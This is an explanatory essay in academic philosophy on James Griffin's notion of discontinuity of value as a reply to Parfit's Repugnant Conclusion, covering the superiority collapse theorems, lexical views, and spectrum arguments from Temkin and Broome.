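# James Griffin's discontinuity of value as a reply to the Repugnant Conclusion

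## What did Griffin mean by discontinuity, and how would it block the Repugnant Conclusion?

In value theory, a discontinuity holds between two goods when enough of one is better than any amount of the other. The philosopher James Griffin gave the relation this name in *Well-Being* (1986), where his main subject was how people rank the things that make their own lives go well. In an endnote, he applied the idea to population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit had argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that plausible premises about such outcomes lead to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion. Griffin suggested that a discontinuity might block this argument.

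### The Repugnant Conclusion and the scale behind it

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that for any population of people with very good lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) compares ten billion people who have a very high quality of life with Z, an enormous population whose lives contain nothing bad, but whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit expects most readers to think Z is much worse.

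The total view leads most directly to the Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that one population is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. If the ten billion good lives have a welfare of 100 each and the drab lives 0.1, the good lives contain 10 billion × 100 = 1 trillion units. The total view therefore ranks a population at 0.1 higher once it has more than 1 trillion ÷ 0.1 = 10 trillion members. Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives the general case, in which m people at level z have a greater total than n people at level a whenever m > na/z. For any positive z, some m is large enough. Parfit compares welfare to milk, since the largest quantity of milk could be in a huge number of bottles with one drop in each.

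Parfit can also reach the Repugnant Conclusion without the total view. He starts with a population, A, whose members have very good lives. A+ is the same population plus some further people, whose lives are worse but well worth living and whose existence affects no one in A. Parfit finds it hard to believe that A+ is worse than A. In a third outcome, B, everyone in A+ is brought to the same level, and the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose. B has more welfare than A+ and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. By completeness, of any two outcomes one is at least as good as the other, so if A+ is not worse than A, it is at least as good as A. By transitivity, if B is better than A+ and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A, even though everyone in B is worse off than the people in A. Repeating these steps eventually leads to a population whose lives are barely worth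 living. Parfit calls the clash between this reasoning and the belief that B is worse than A the Mere Addition Paradox.

Griffin's reply concerns measurement. The sum with ten trillion lives works because the real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that however small a positive number x is, and however large y is, some whole number of x's adds up to at least y. Applied to goods, this becomes the claim that enough of any good thing is at least as good as any given amount of any other. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but who will presumably change their mind if the Copenhagen trip gets enough extra days.

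The total view does not include this claim. It ranks populations by their totals, whatever structure those totals have. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) scores each life on two dimensions, an important one (such as friendship or knowledge) and a trivial one (such as mild sensory pleasure). Ten billion lives at (1, 0) sum to (10 billion, 0), while m drab lives at (0, 0.1) sum to (0, 0.1m). If the important dimension decides and the trivial one only breaks ties, the good population has the greater total for every value of m, so the total view holds without implying the Repugnant Conclusion. Nebel goes on to reject an ordering this rigid, and Griffin never proposed one, or any other scoring system. But the example shows that deriving the Repugnant Conclusion requires a premise about the scale of value in addition to the total view.

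### Trumping and discontinuity

Griffin distinguishes two ways in which a good can violate the Archimedean property. In trumping, which later writers call strong superiority, one unit of A is better than any number of units of B. In discontinuity, now usually called weak superiority, some number m of units of A is better than any number of units of B. The same m must work for every number of units of B, because if m could grow with that number, the relation would hold between almost any two goods. But m may still be very large. Knutsson (2016), writing about the parallel relation between bad things, allows that "enough" might mean all the horrors in all the world's war zones and torture chambers.

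The idea predates Griffin's names for it. Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century and W. D. Ross in the twentieth placed virtue above any amount of pleasure. John Stuart Mill placed some pleasures above any quantity of others. Franz Brentano thought that a class of goods could increase forever without exceeding the value of a given finite good.

Discontinuity takes two forms, both quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In the first, enough of A outranks any amount of B. In the second, B counts in the ordinary way up to a certain quantity, after which even a little of A is worth more than any further amount of B. Someone with a decent income might hold the second view about friendship and money, putting money first up to a point but then valuing the slightest deepening of a friendship above any rise in pay. Only the first form compares a quantity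 of A with B alone, and Griffin needs that form when he turns to populations.

Griffin classes discontinuity as a kind of incommensurability, though the word can mislead. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, list the five kinds he recognised: incomparability, trumping, weighting, discontinuity and pluralism. When two things are incomparable, neither is better and they are not equally good, whereas a discontinuity is a very definite ranking. Mozaffar Qizilbash, in a chapter of the same volume, adds that Griffin denied that prudential values, the values that make a life good for the person who lives it, are ever incomparable. His proposal therefore doesn't require giving up completeness or transitivity, which is much of its appeal as a reply to Parfit.

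As an example, Griffin compares fifty years of life at a very high level with years barely worth living. The high level allows for good personal relations, an appreciation of beauty, some grasp of what makes life worthwhile and the chance to achieve something. At the low level a person has "just enough surplus of simple pleasure over pain to go on with it". Griffin thinks it plausible that the fifty years are more valuable than any number of years at the low level. He finds such claims more convincing when they compare concrete stretches of life than when they compare abstract values such as beauty and pleasure. He also saw that a series of Dutch paintings, each slightly less good than the last, would challenge these claims.

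Griffin calls the preference for the fifty years a "basic preference". On his theory, well-being consists in the fulfilment of informed desires, so an informed person's ranking of whole ways of living comes first and isn't derived from measuring the value in each life. He also proposes what he calls "the suspension of addition", on which each drab year keeps its full value, yet the years "cannot add up to" the value of the better life. He says expressly that he does not mean the familiar case in which a good piles up for ever without overtaking another because each new unit is worth less than the one before. In that case, if the first drab year is worth 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, the total never passes 2, so no number of such years could outweigh a life worth 3. Full value without addition is a strange combination, and Jensen proves that if value is additive, weak superiority implies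 strong superiority.

Parfit reached a similar verdict in the same year by comparing two imagined futures. In the Century of Ecstasy, he lives another hundred years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he lives forever at a level barely worth living, a life of muzak and potatoes. He rejects the argument that the eternity must eventually be better because the century has finite value and each drab day adds the same small amount. He claims that each drab day has some value for him, but that no amount of this value could be as good for him as the century. This goes further than Griffin's example, which allows any finite number of drab years but not an infinite number.

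These examples rest on considered preferences that not everyone shares. Nebel recalls that J. M. E. McTaggart, writing in 1927, compared a million years rich in knowledge, virtue and love with an "oyster-like" existence containing very slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart concluded that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough, though he knew that others would find this repugnant. Readers may also be imagining that the oyster gets bored, which would make its later years worth less. Nebel therefore supposes that it cannot get bored and remembers nothing, so that the second half of its life adds as much value as the first. Many people still prefer the richer life, which is evidence for Griffin's view, but McTaggart could consistently discount this kind of evidence.

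### Note 27

Griffin applies discontinuity to populations in part of a single endnote (*Well-Being*, p. 340, n. 27). He observes that Parfit seems to rely on a "totting-up conception" of well-being, which places it on "a single continuous additive scale" where small numbers, added often enough, exceed any larger one. Griffin says this seems untrue of the values within a life, and he thinks it likely that the same failure "would get transferred to interpersonal calculation", meaning sums across different people. If so, a certain number of people at a high level might be better than a far larger number whose lives are just worth living, and one could stop the descent towards Z at the point where the capacities for beauty, deep love and accomplishment all disappear.

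Griffin's note is a tentative conjecture about where Parfit's reasoning might fail. He writes that Parfit "seems" to assume the scale, that the assumption "seems" false, and that the transfer "would seem likely", and he opens his claim about populations with "Perhaps it is better". He does not say how many people are enough or how high their level must be, and he gives no argument for the transfer.

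If welfare at the level of Z cannot add up to welfare at the level of A, the ratio a/z in the earlier calculation is not a finite number, so no m satisfies m > na/z. On the route through A+, the argument would have to fail at the levelling step where the better-off lose the last of the higher goods. The gains to everyone else would not compensate for that loss, so B would not be better than A+.

### From one life to many

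A ranking of goods within a life does not fix a ranking of populations, so Griffin's reply depends on whether discontinuity carries over from one to the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz identify several places where superiority might enter between particular goods and the value of a whole population. It might lie in how momentary pleasures combine into the pleasantness of a life, in how pleasure contributes to a person's welfare, or in how the welfare of many lives contributes to the value of a population. These possibilities are logically independent. One could hold that enough trivial pleasures can always outweigh fine ones in a person's welfare, and still think that a life with some fine pleasures adds more to a population than any number of lives without them.

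A discontinuity within a life also doesn't guarantee one across lives, which is a problem for Griffin. Suppose that simple pleasures, however long they last, can contribute at most 1 unit to a person's welfare, while a life with love and accomplishment reaches 100. The discontinuity within a life is then complete. Yet a drab life with only simple pleasures can still have a welfare of up to 1, and under the total view more than a trillion lives at 1 outweigh ten billion lives at 100. Jensen concludes more generally that the Repugnant Conclusion returns if the lower goods have a finite ceiling within a life and the total view then sums welfare across lives. Griffin would reply that he didn't mean a ceiling by suspended addition. Even so, people's preference for fifty good years over any number of drab ones could reflect either a ceiling or suspended addition, and only suspended addition helps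 against the Repugnant Conclusion.

One way to support extending discontinuity from single lives to populations is to imagine one person living through all the lives in a population in turn. If it would be better to live one life in a world J than any number of lives in the slightly worse world K, then J seems the better world. Matthew Rendall accepts this inference when only J and K are compared, but argues that it fails when K is compared with J+, which is J with extra people added. The added people have their own preferences and would gain from a move to K, and nobody else's preference for the lives in J cancels that gain. If Rendall is right, Griffin's suggestion answers the direct comparison of a small happy population with a large drab one but does not resolve the Mere Addition Paradox.

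The separateness of persons can also count in Griffin's favour. In the Drab Eternity one person collects all the drab days, whereas nobody collects the drab lives in Z. If the century is better even when someone enjoys the whole of the alternative, the case against Z looks at least as strong. Nebel gives a further reason for treating the two problems alike: it is not repugnant to think that enough very short oyster-like lives would be better than some number of very long ones. The Repugnant Conclusion therefore seems to offend because the richer values found in excellent lives are lost, and the same loss explains the preference within one life. These considerations make it reasonable to extend the judgement about one life to populations, but they do not prove that it extends.

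Moreno (2025), in *The (im)possibility of prudence*, raises a doubt about the starting point. Moreno treats a life as a finite sequence of equal periods, each with its own level of well-being, and proves that no ranking of all such lives meets six conditions for being satisfactory. First, the ranking should be transitive. Second, of two equally long lives with steady well-being, the one with the higher level should be better. Third, improving every period of a life and adding further good ones should not make it worse. The fourth and fifth conditions are that a one-unit advantage in a single period should not outweigh every possible number of gains in other periods, whether those gains bring the other periods up to nearly the same level or raise them from barely positive to very high levels. Sixth, it should not always be possible to beat an excellent life with one that contains a stretch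 of suffering and then enough periods barely worth living. The proof adapts an impossibility theorem from population ethics by Gustaf Arrhenius, replacing people with periods of a life.

A discontinuity within a life thus has an implausible implication of its own. Moreno adapts a view of Nebel's on which a large enough difference in important well-being determines which life is better, and draws the line between trivial and important at 50. On this view, a life at 49 throughout is not better than an equally long life with one period at 50 and all the others at 1, however many periods the two lives contain. Griffin treated the single-life case as secure and reasoned from it to the population case. Moreno's result supports Griffin's sense that the two cases have the same structure, but it also means that the single-life case is nearly as hard as the population case it was supposed to settle.

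Parfit asked, as a separate step, whether his claim about his own future might also hold for outcomes involving whole populations. He called the resulting view Perfectionism. On this view, a change that brings people a great net benefit may still be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Parfit admitted that it seemed to him "at times, crazy". He also considered a variant of Z in which everyone has one of the best experiences once, and muzak and potatoes for the rest of their lives. He still found it hard to believe that this Z would be better than ten billion excellent lives, but he found the belief less repugnant. This suggests that the repugnance comes partly from the loss of the higher goods, as Griffin's note implies, and partly from the low level of each life.

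Jensen distinguishes Griffin's suggestion from Parfit's Lexical View, with which Roger Crisp had identified it. The Lexical View keeps an ordinary Archimedean scale of welfare, but marks two levels on it and gives lives above the upper level a weight that no number of lives below the lower level can match. Its defenders must explain why some people's welfare should count for less. Concern for people's good does not explain this, and neither does equality, because everyone within each of the two populations is equally well off. Griffin needs no such weights, because he claims that the welfare in the lower lives, even counted at its full value, does not add up to the welfare in the higher ones.

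Jensen thinks the note most deserves attention on this reading, and Griffin's talk of scales and calculation fits it. Other passages suggest a different reading. Griffin was sceptical about measuring welfare on any scale where the size of differences has meaning, and he took the ranking of lives to rest on basic preference. One could treat the ranking of populations in the same way, as a judgement that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, made without adding up their value. The total view survives on the measurement reading, with only its arithmetic changed, but it does not survive if the ranking of populations is basic, because addition then no longer settles which population is better.

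## Can "enough" outrank "any amount" if value adds up?

Griffin's suggestion needs weak superiority without strong superiority. Enough excellent lives must outrank any number of drab ones, but a single excellent life need not. Jensen (2008), in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proved that weak superiority implies strong superiority if value adds up, so if some number of excellent lives outranks any number of drab ones, a single excellent life does too.

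### The collapse

The proof assumes Independence. This condition holds if replacing a part of any whole gives a whole that is at least as good exactly when the new part is at least as good as the old one. Additive value satisfies Independence, because a swap changes the total by the difference in value between the two parts. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that Independence could hold without additivity. It requires only that the order of the parts' contributions stay the same from one whole to another, while their sizes may vary.

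Population ethicists call the condition separability, and Nebel gives the usual reason for accepting it. Someone deciding whether to have a child, or which of two groups to help, does not need to find out how many people live on distant planets or how well off they are. Separability explains why the decision-maker can ignore those people.

Suppose now that A is weakly superior to B but not strongly superior to it.

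1. Since A is not strongly superior, there is some number k such that one unit of A is not better than k units of B. By completeness, k units of B are at least as good as one unit of A.
2. Take two units of A and replace one of them with k units of B. By Independence, the mixed whole is at least as good as the two units of A.
3. Replace the remaining unit of A with another k units of B. The result is again at least as good, so by transitivity 2k units of B are at least as good as two units of A.
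4. Further swaps show that 3k units of B match three units of A, and that mk units match m units, whatever m may be.

But weak superiority requires some number m such that m units of A are better than any number of units of B, including mk. The supposition is therefore false. In Nebel's example, if a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life, then ten billion excellent lives cannot be better than every number of mediocre lives, because 10 quadrillion mediocre lives (10 billion × 1 million) would be at least as good.

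Jensen also applies the result to single lives. Griffin imagines someone who gradually loses the appreciation of beauty and gets "kicks of kitsch" instead, which have some value but of an inferior kind. If the contributions of the two values to a life add up, and enough appreciation of beauty outranks any amount of kitsch, then even the faintest appreciation of beauty outranks any amount of kitsch. Griffin thought the claim about "enough" more plausible than the claim about the smallest amount, but if the contributions add up, he cannot accept the first claim and reject the second.

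Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, showed that half of the Independence axiom is enough to prove the theorem. Weak Independence keeps the rule that replacing a part with one at least as good makes the whole at least as good, and drops the converse. The four steps above never use the converse, although the theorem had been stated with the full axiom for eighteen years.

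Weak Independence can hold where Independence fails. Suppose that a collection of paintings is only as good as its best painting. Replacing a painting with a better one never makes the collection worse, so Weak Independence holds. Independence fails because a decent sketch is better than a poor one, but neither improves a collection that already contains a masterpiece. Cato's proof shows that a defender of Griffin cannot keep weak superiority without strong by adopting a view of this kind, where differences between parts can vanish inside a larger whole. Anyone who wants weak superiority without strong, and who keeps completeness and transitivity, must say that replacing a part with something at least as good sometimes makes the whole worse. For example, a million drab lives might be as good as one excellent life when nobody else exists, yet replacing that life with them might make things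 worse when other people do exist.

Cato mentions a still weaker condition, which requires only that such a replacement not make the whole worse. If completeness holds, "not worse" means the same as "at least as good", so the weaker condition helps only someone who also gives up completeness.

### Keeping addition

One response is to keep addition and accept strong superiority, as in the two-dimensional scoring that Nebel considers. Each life gets a pair of scores (h, l), where h measures its higher goods and l its lower goods. Populations are ranked by their total h, and total l only breaks ties. This scoring does not make the higher good infinitely valuable, which would be awkward because, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note, two infinitely valuable things would be hard to rank above one.

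The original Repugnant Conclusion does not follow, because drab lives at (0, 0.1) contain none of the higher good. But a single life at (0.001, 0), with only a trace of the higher good, is also better than any number of drab lives. Because the higher good adds up in the ordinary way, slightly more than a quadrillion lives at (0.001, 0) are better than ten billion excellent lives at (100, 0).

Jensen finds this "still" a "rather repugnant conclusion". In the model, even poorer lives rank below those with a trace of the higher good, but any number of excellent lives can still be outweighed by enough lives with only that trace. He concedes that much depends on where the zero of the scale lies and where the discontinuity begins, since a life just above the break may not be so bad.

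He also derives a version of what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. If we add one person whose life is slightly bad on the higher dimension, at (−0.001, 0), to any number n of drab lives, the total is (−0.001, 0.1n). This is worse than (0, 0), the value of a world with no people. So it would be better if nobody existed than if one person suffered a little in this way and any number of others had lives worth living. How absurd this is depends on how mild the suffering can be. Many people would accept that no quantity of muzak and potatoes makes up for it if only torture or something comparable counts on the higher dimension, but hardly anyone would if a slight disappointment in love counts too.

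Nebel similarly defends the total view against the charge of repugnance. The charge depends on the assumption that the higher good comes in arbitrarily small amounts, and on some theories of well-being it does not. A life might simply be autonomous or not, or meaningful or not. Or the higher good might combine several goods, so that a life has any of it only if it contains everything Griffin lists for his fifty good years. Even a life with the least possible amount of the higher good would then be quite good, and it need not be repugnant that enough of these lives are better than a smaller number of still richer ones.

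Griffin's endnote is compatible with this but does not settle it. He would stop the slide where the capacities for beauty, love and accomplishment "all disappear", which Jensen takes to mean that a life with the smallest degree of just one higher value is still above the line. On that reading, the repugnance remains. Requiring the whole combination removes it but creates another problem, because someone with deep friendships and a love of music, but no chance to accomplish anything, would then score zero on the higher dimension, just like the oyster. One life with the full set would be better than any number of lives like that.

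The pair model has a further achievement to its credit. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations meets a short list of plausible conditions, and he regards the sixth as the strongest. Its five conditions are roughly these:

- If two populations are equally large, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
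- A slight loss to one person can be made up for by giving enough other people very good lives instead of barely good ones.
- A slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- There is some number of bad lives, at some level, whose addition is never better than the addition of good lives.
- Adding enough very good lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of very bad lives together with any number of barely good ones.

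Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, proved that the pair model satisfies all five conditions. Arrhenius's theorem assumes that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare, which lets him take someone from a very good life to a very bad one by repeating small losses, each of them compensated. In the pair model, a slight step changes only l, and no number of such steps changes h. The second condition holds because a slight loss to one person leaves the higher total unchanged, while giving others very good lives raises it. The fifth holds because very good lives raise the higher total and very bad lives lower it, however much barely good lives change the lower total.

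The result depends on welfare having this structure, and Carlson doubts that the smallest amount of one component of welfare trumps any amount of another. He sketches a subtler theory on which no single good is superior. A life containing only one or two kinds of good can always improve a little, but it can reach a very high level only by gaining a new kind of good, and that gain is never slight. His proof still shows that, with strong superiority, the total view can consistently satisfy conditions that seemed jointly impossible. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, accepts the counterexample but proves that the impossibility returns when the conditions concern risks of losses rather than certain losses.

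Nebel wants to keep addition without strong superiority, so he gives up completeness. On his lexical-threshold view, the trivial dimension stops mattering only when one outcome leads by more than a fixed amount on the important dimension. Suppose this threshold is 1,000, an excellent life scores 100 on the important dimension, and a drab life scores 0.1 on the trivial one. Eleven excellent lives, which total 1,100, are then better than any number of drab lives. A lead below the threshold outweighs only a limited trivial loss. If one important point outweighs anything less than 1,000 trivial points, a single excellent life is better than any number of drab lives below a million. At a million or more, neither outcome is better, and they are not equally good.

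This gives Griffin his "enough", but part of the collapse remains. If some number of drab lives were better than one excellent life, repeating the swap would show that a larger number was better than eleven excellent lives. So no number of drab lives can be better than even one excellent life. Nebel finds this easier to accept than strong superiority, because it can leave us free to choose either option. Given enough minor headaches, it may be permissible either to relieve them or to spare a prisoner a few hours of torture. But if we could spare the prisoner a whole year of torture, relieving the headaches would be wrong however many there were. Nebel has since come to doubt that incomparability is possible at all, and Griffin could not easily borrow the solution because he denied that the values in a life are ever incomparable.

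### Giving up Independence

The alternative is to let the value of a part depend on what else the whole contains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe goods whose further units each add half as much as the unit before. If the first unit of A is worth 3 and the first unit of B is worth 2, three units of B are worth 2 + 1 + ½ = 3.5, more than one unit of A. But two units of A are worth 3 + 1½ = 4.5, more than any number of units of B, whose total value always stays below 4. A is therefore weakly superior to B without being strongly superior.

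The example also shows that the proof fails at the step where it replaces a unit of A with three units of B. This should be an improvement, because three units of B are better than one of A when compared alone. But if three units of B are already present, and goods of different kinds simply add, the replacement lowers the total value from 6.5 to about 3.9.

Jensen shows that a ceiling of this kind is unavoidable whenever real numbers represent the ranking, with higher numbers for better things. If m units of A are better than any number of units of B, the number for those m units is higher than the number for any quantity of B, so the value of B is bounded. Weak superiority therefore need not mark a great difference between two goods, since it depends on how the total value of each grows as units are added. A can even be weakly superior to B when one unit of B is better than one unit of A,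 if the total value of A levels off later or not at all.

Applied to populations, this means each additional drab life adds less than the one before, until further lives add almost nothing. Jensen mainly objects that a person's weight then depends on how many others live at the same level. He can think of no reason of beneficence to give one of two equally well-off people more weight than the other. The objection is especially damaging because he had praised Griffin's suggestion for avoiding the unequal weights of Parfit's Lexical View.

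The ceiling alone does not quite establish this. The numbers show only which things are better, and one can fit any rising series under a ceiling without changing its order, for instance by replacing n with n/(n + 1). But the objection does not depend on the numbers. If some number of drab lives matches one excellent life, but no number matches m excellent lives, then there is a largest group of excellent lives that drab lives can match. If that group gains one more excellent life, no number of drab lives can match it. So either drab lives count for less or excellent lives count for more as there are more of them. Either way, what a person adds depends on how many other people there are, which conflicts with the reason for ignoring distant planets.

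Arrhenius also raises an objection about equality. His Inequality Aversion condition involves three levels of welfare: high, low and slightly lower still. For any number of people at the high level, it requires that there be some number at the lowest level such that moving everyone to the middle level would be at least as good. Suppose we start with enough excellent lives to outrank any number of drab ones, then add many people whose lives are very drab but worth living. If this addition does not make things worse, and equality at a slightly less drab level is at least as good as the result, then by transitivity a large drab population is at least as good as the excellent one, which contradicts the starting point. Griffin must therefore reject Inequality Aversion or still face Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which has the same two steps of adding people and then equalising their welfare.

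Rejecting Inequality Aversion seems the better option. Carlson imagines that the middle level differs from the lowest by a single second of mild pleasure. The condition then implies that, if enough people are at the lowest level, giving everyone the extra second is at least as good as lifting a great many of them to the best life imaginable. He also thinks the name is misleading, because the ordinary total view satisfies the condition and his own pair model violates it, yet neither gives weight to how welfare is distributed. Jensen likewise gives Arrhenius's objection little weight, because someone who already believes that no number of drab lives makes up for the loss of the excellent ones has no reason to accept that tiny gains to the drab lives could do so.

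### Griffin's own words

Griffin denies that drab years lose value as they accumulate, which rules out the diminishing value that Jensen derives from giving up Independence. But he also writes of "enough" and of "a certain number of people", which rules out the strong superiority that comes with additive value.

Griffin's doubts about cardinal scales, on which the size of differences has meaning, favour giving up Independence. If he ranks populations directly instead of summing welfare, he can hold that a certain number of excellent lives is better than any number of drab ones without holding that a single excellent life is. He could still deny that drab lives have diminishing value, because without a cardinal scale it makes no sense to ask whether the millionth drab life adds less than the first. But Independence concerns only which things are better, so giving up the scale does not remove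 it. Griffin would still have to explain why some number of drab lives can take the place of one excellent life when nobody else exists, but not when enough other excellent lives exist.

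## Where in a series of small steps would the break fall?

Griffin's example of the Dutch paintings is the hardest case for his own view. Fifty years with the best of them would be very good, but fifty-five years with slightly lesser ones seem better, and sixty years with paintings a little worse than those seem better still. If every such exchange is an improvement, the series eventually reaches a longer life surrounded by kitsch, and by transitivity that life is better than the original fifty years, which Griffin did not believe.

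Griffin saw a sorites paradox here. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. He also saw a slippery slope, on which each small concession makes the next one easier. He therefore refused to reason step by step, which fits his view that people rank whole ways of living first. But if the kitsch life is worse and betterness is transitive, at least one of the exchanges was not an improvement, and his refusal to take the steps does not identify which one.

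### Temkin's spectrum argument

Larry Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, develops the same problem with pain, building on an argument that Stuart Rachels devised in 1993. Temkin asks audiences whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. He also asks whether it would be better to have fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, or sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that more than 95% of the thousands of people he has asked chose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second, however long the life.

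Now suppose that torture lasts two years, a slightly milder pain four years, a milder one again eight years, and so on down to the extra mosquito bite (in an earlier version, a hangnail) that lasts a lifetime. Three claims about this series seem true:

- A finite number of slight reductions leads from torture to the mosquito bite.
- Each pain is worse than the one before, because it is only slightly milder and lasts much longer.
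- The torture is worse than the mosquito bite, however long the bite lasts.

The second claim implies that the torture is better than the next pain, which is better than the one after it, and so on to the end. It follows by transitivity that the torture is better than the mosquito bite, which contradicts the third claim.

Temkin used to conclude that betterness is not transitive. He explores the view that the factors relevant to comparing two outcomes may depend on which outcomes are being compared. Extra duration could then matter a lot between neighbouring pains but hardly at all between torture and a mosquito bite. He now says only that one of the claims must be given up. Giving up transitivity would undermine the way we choose among several options. Someone who test-drives seven cars and discards the loser of each comparison assumes that no discarded car could be better than the final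 winner, but without transitivity one could be.

Griffin kept the transitivity of "better than", so he had to deny that every step is an improvement. Temkin objected that a small difference in degree need never make a difference in kind, and Griffin answered that at some stage it does. Neither remark settles much, because Griffin did not identify the stage, and Temkin's objection allows that a difference in kind may still arise.

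John Broome distrusted the third claim, arguing that intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable. The numbers in Temkin's series are huge. If the duration doubles thirty times, the last pain lasts more than two billion years. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, answers the same suggestion about populations by arguing that we can understand the belief that no number would be enough without being able to imagine very large numbers. Broome's reply is also weaker against Griffin's example of the paintings. If each exchange adds five years, twenty exchanges lead to only 150 years of kitsch, which is not hard to imagine.

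### Objects worth 5, 3 and 2

The argument also applies to populations. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius derives the Repugnant Conclusion from transitivity and two conditions. The first, an assumption from his sixth theorem, is that finitely many slight steps connect any two levels of welfare. The second, which he calls Quantity, is that for any number of people at one positive level, some larger number at a slightly lower positive level would be better. Anyone who thinks that enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones has to reject one of these conditions. If slight steps do connect the levels, Quantity must fail at some step.

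Jesper Ryberg had used this kind of reasoning against the idea of higher pleasures. He argued that if the first item in a series is discontinuous with the last, some item must be discontinuous with its neighbour, which is hard to believe when neighbours differ only slightly. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed in *Millian Superiorities* that this inference holds for weak superiority but not for strong superiority.

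Their example has three objects, worth 5, 3 and 2. Each further copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before, as with the goods worth 3 and 2 in the previous section, so the total values approach limits of 10, 6 and 4.

| Value of one copy | Value of two copies | Limit for any number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |

One copy of the first object is worth 5, and any number of copies of the third are worth less than 4 in total, so the first is strongly superior to the third. But the first is not strongly superior to the second, since three copies of the second are worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25. The second and third objects are the earlier pair, so the second is only weakly superior to the third. Strong superiority therefore holds between the first and last objects in the series even though it holds at neither step.

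Weak superiority appears at both steps, because two copies of the first object are worth 7.5, which is more than any number of copies of the second.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that a break of this weaker sort is unavoidable if betterness is complete and transitive. Suppose that m copies of the first object in a series are better than any number of copies of the last. If those m copies are also better than any number of copies of the second object, the first object is weakly superior to the second, and the break is there. Otherwise, by completeness, some number of copies of the second object is at least as good as those m copies and so, by transitivity, better than any number of copies of the last. The second object is then weakly superior to the last, and we can repeat the reasoning with the third object. If no earlier pair contains a break, the final pair does.

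The proof does not use Independence. With Independence, or just the half of it that Cato used, strong superiority would also have to hold between some pair of neighbours.

If Griffin was right that enough years with the best paintings outrank any number of years with kitsch, he was also right that there is a break somewhere between them. At some point there are two neighbouring grades such that enough years with the better one outrank any number of years with the slightly worse one. But the theorem does not show that these two grades differ in kind.

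### Two readings of the result

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree on what to conclude and left the decision to the reader in their 2005 paper. One possible conclusion is that a series of small worsenings never leads to anything radically worse. If so, wherever such a series connects two goods, the supposed superiority of one over the other disappears on reflection. This would rule out most of Griffin's examples, since nearly everything he valued can decline gradually.

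The other reading accepts that weak superiority need not mark a large difference in value. Suppose two objects are worth 3 and 2.9, and each further copy again adds half as much as the one before. The total value then approaches 6 for copies of the first and 5.8 for copies of the second. Five copies of the first are worth about 5.81, more than any number of copies of the second, so the first is weakly superior even though the two objects are almost equally good. If the second object is worth 2.99, nine copies of the first are needed. More copies are needed as the difference between the objects shrinks, which makes the break easier to accept.

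The second reading lets Griffin keep his ranking, but he can no longer treat a discontinuity as evidence that two goods differ greatly in value. He would have to rely more on strong superiority, which holds between the fifty good years, taken as a single block, and one drab year. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think strong superiority does seem to require a considerable difference in value, though not an infinite one.

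They later suggested that each reading may suit different goods. It is hard to believe that enough pleasures of one intensity outrank any number of slightly less intense pleasures. Breaks are easier to accept if a good life consists of several different goods, such as achievement and knowledge. Temkin's pains resemble the first case, while love, beauty and accomplishment, which Griffin cared about most, resemble the second.

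### Steps that never reach the bottom

Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that many of these series don't get as far as their proponents suppose. Parfit starts from the premise that for any population with lives worth living, some much larger population with slightly worse lives would be better, and infers that a series of such improvements reaches lives barely worth living. But the steps may shrink. If welfare starts at 100 and falls by 25, then 12.5, then 6.25 and so on, it never reaches 50. Every population in this series can be better than the one before it even if no population at level 50 or below is better than the first. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve made the same objection to Temkin in 2003.

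The premise allows the size of the acceptable loss to depend on the population. Reaching the bottom requires a stronger claim, that there is a finite list of levels, from excellent to drab, where greater numbers can make up for the loss at each step down. Broome accepts that this claim implies the Repugnant Conclusion. He points out that the Repugnant Conclusion also implies the claim, since a list with only the top and bottom levels would satisfy it, and he thinks we cannot reliably distinguish the claim from the premise by intuition. He finds nothing implausible in Griffin's kind of discontinuity, which he considers just a slightly strengthened denial of the Repugnant Conclusion.

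On Broome's account, for any excellent population there may be a level of welfare such that no number of people at or below it would be better than that population. In a fixed series of steps starting from that population, the break falls where the series crosses that level. A different starting population may have a different level, so there need not be a single point on the welfare scale at which lives lose their importance.

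This shows that Griffin's ranking is consistent with a sharp and complete ordering in which many small losses can be made up for, but the crossing is no less strange. If each step in a fixed series adds one second of pain to everyone's life, there is one second that no increase in the number of people could make up for. Broome thinks this should cause no discomfort once we see that such a level is possible. Temkin's audiences seem to disagree, since they preferred the shorter pain without being told how intense or how long the pains were. But they were probably imagining pains of ordinary length, so their answers are weak evidence about pains lasting billions of years.

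### Vague boundaries

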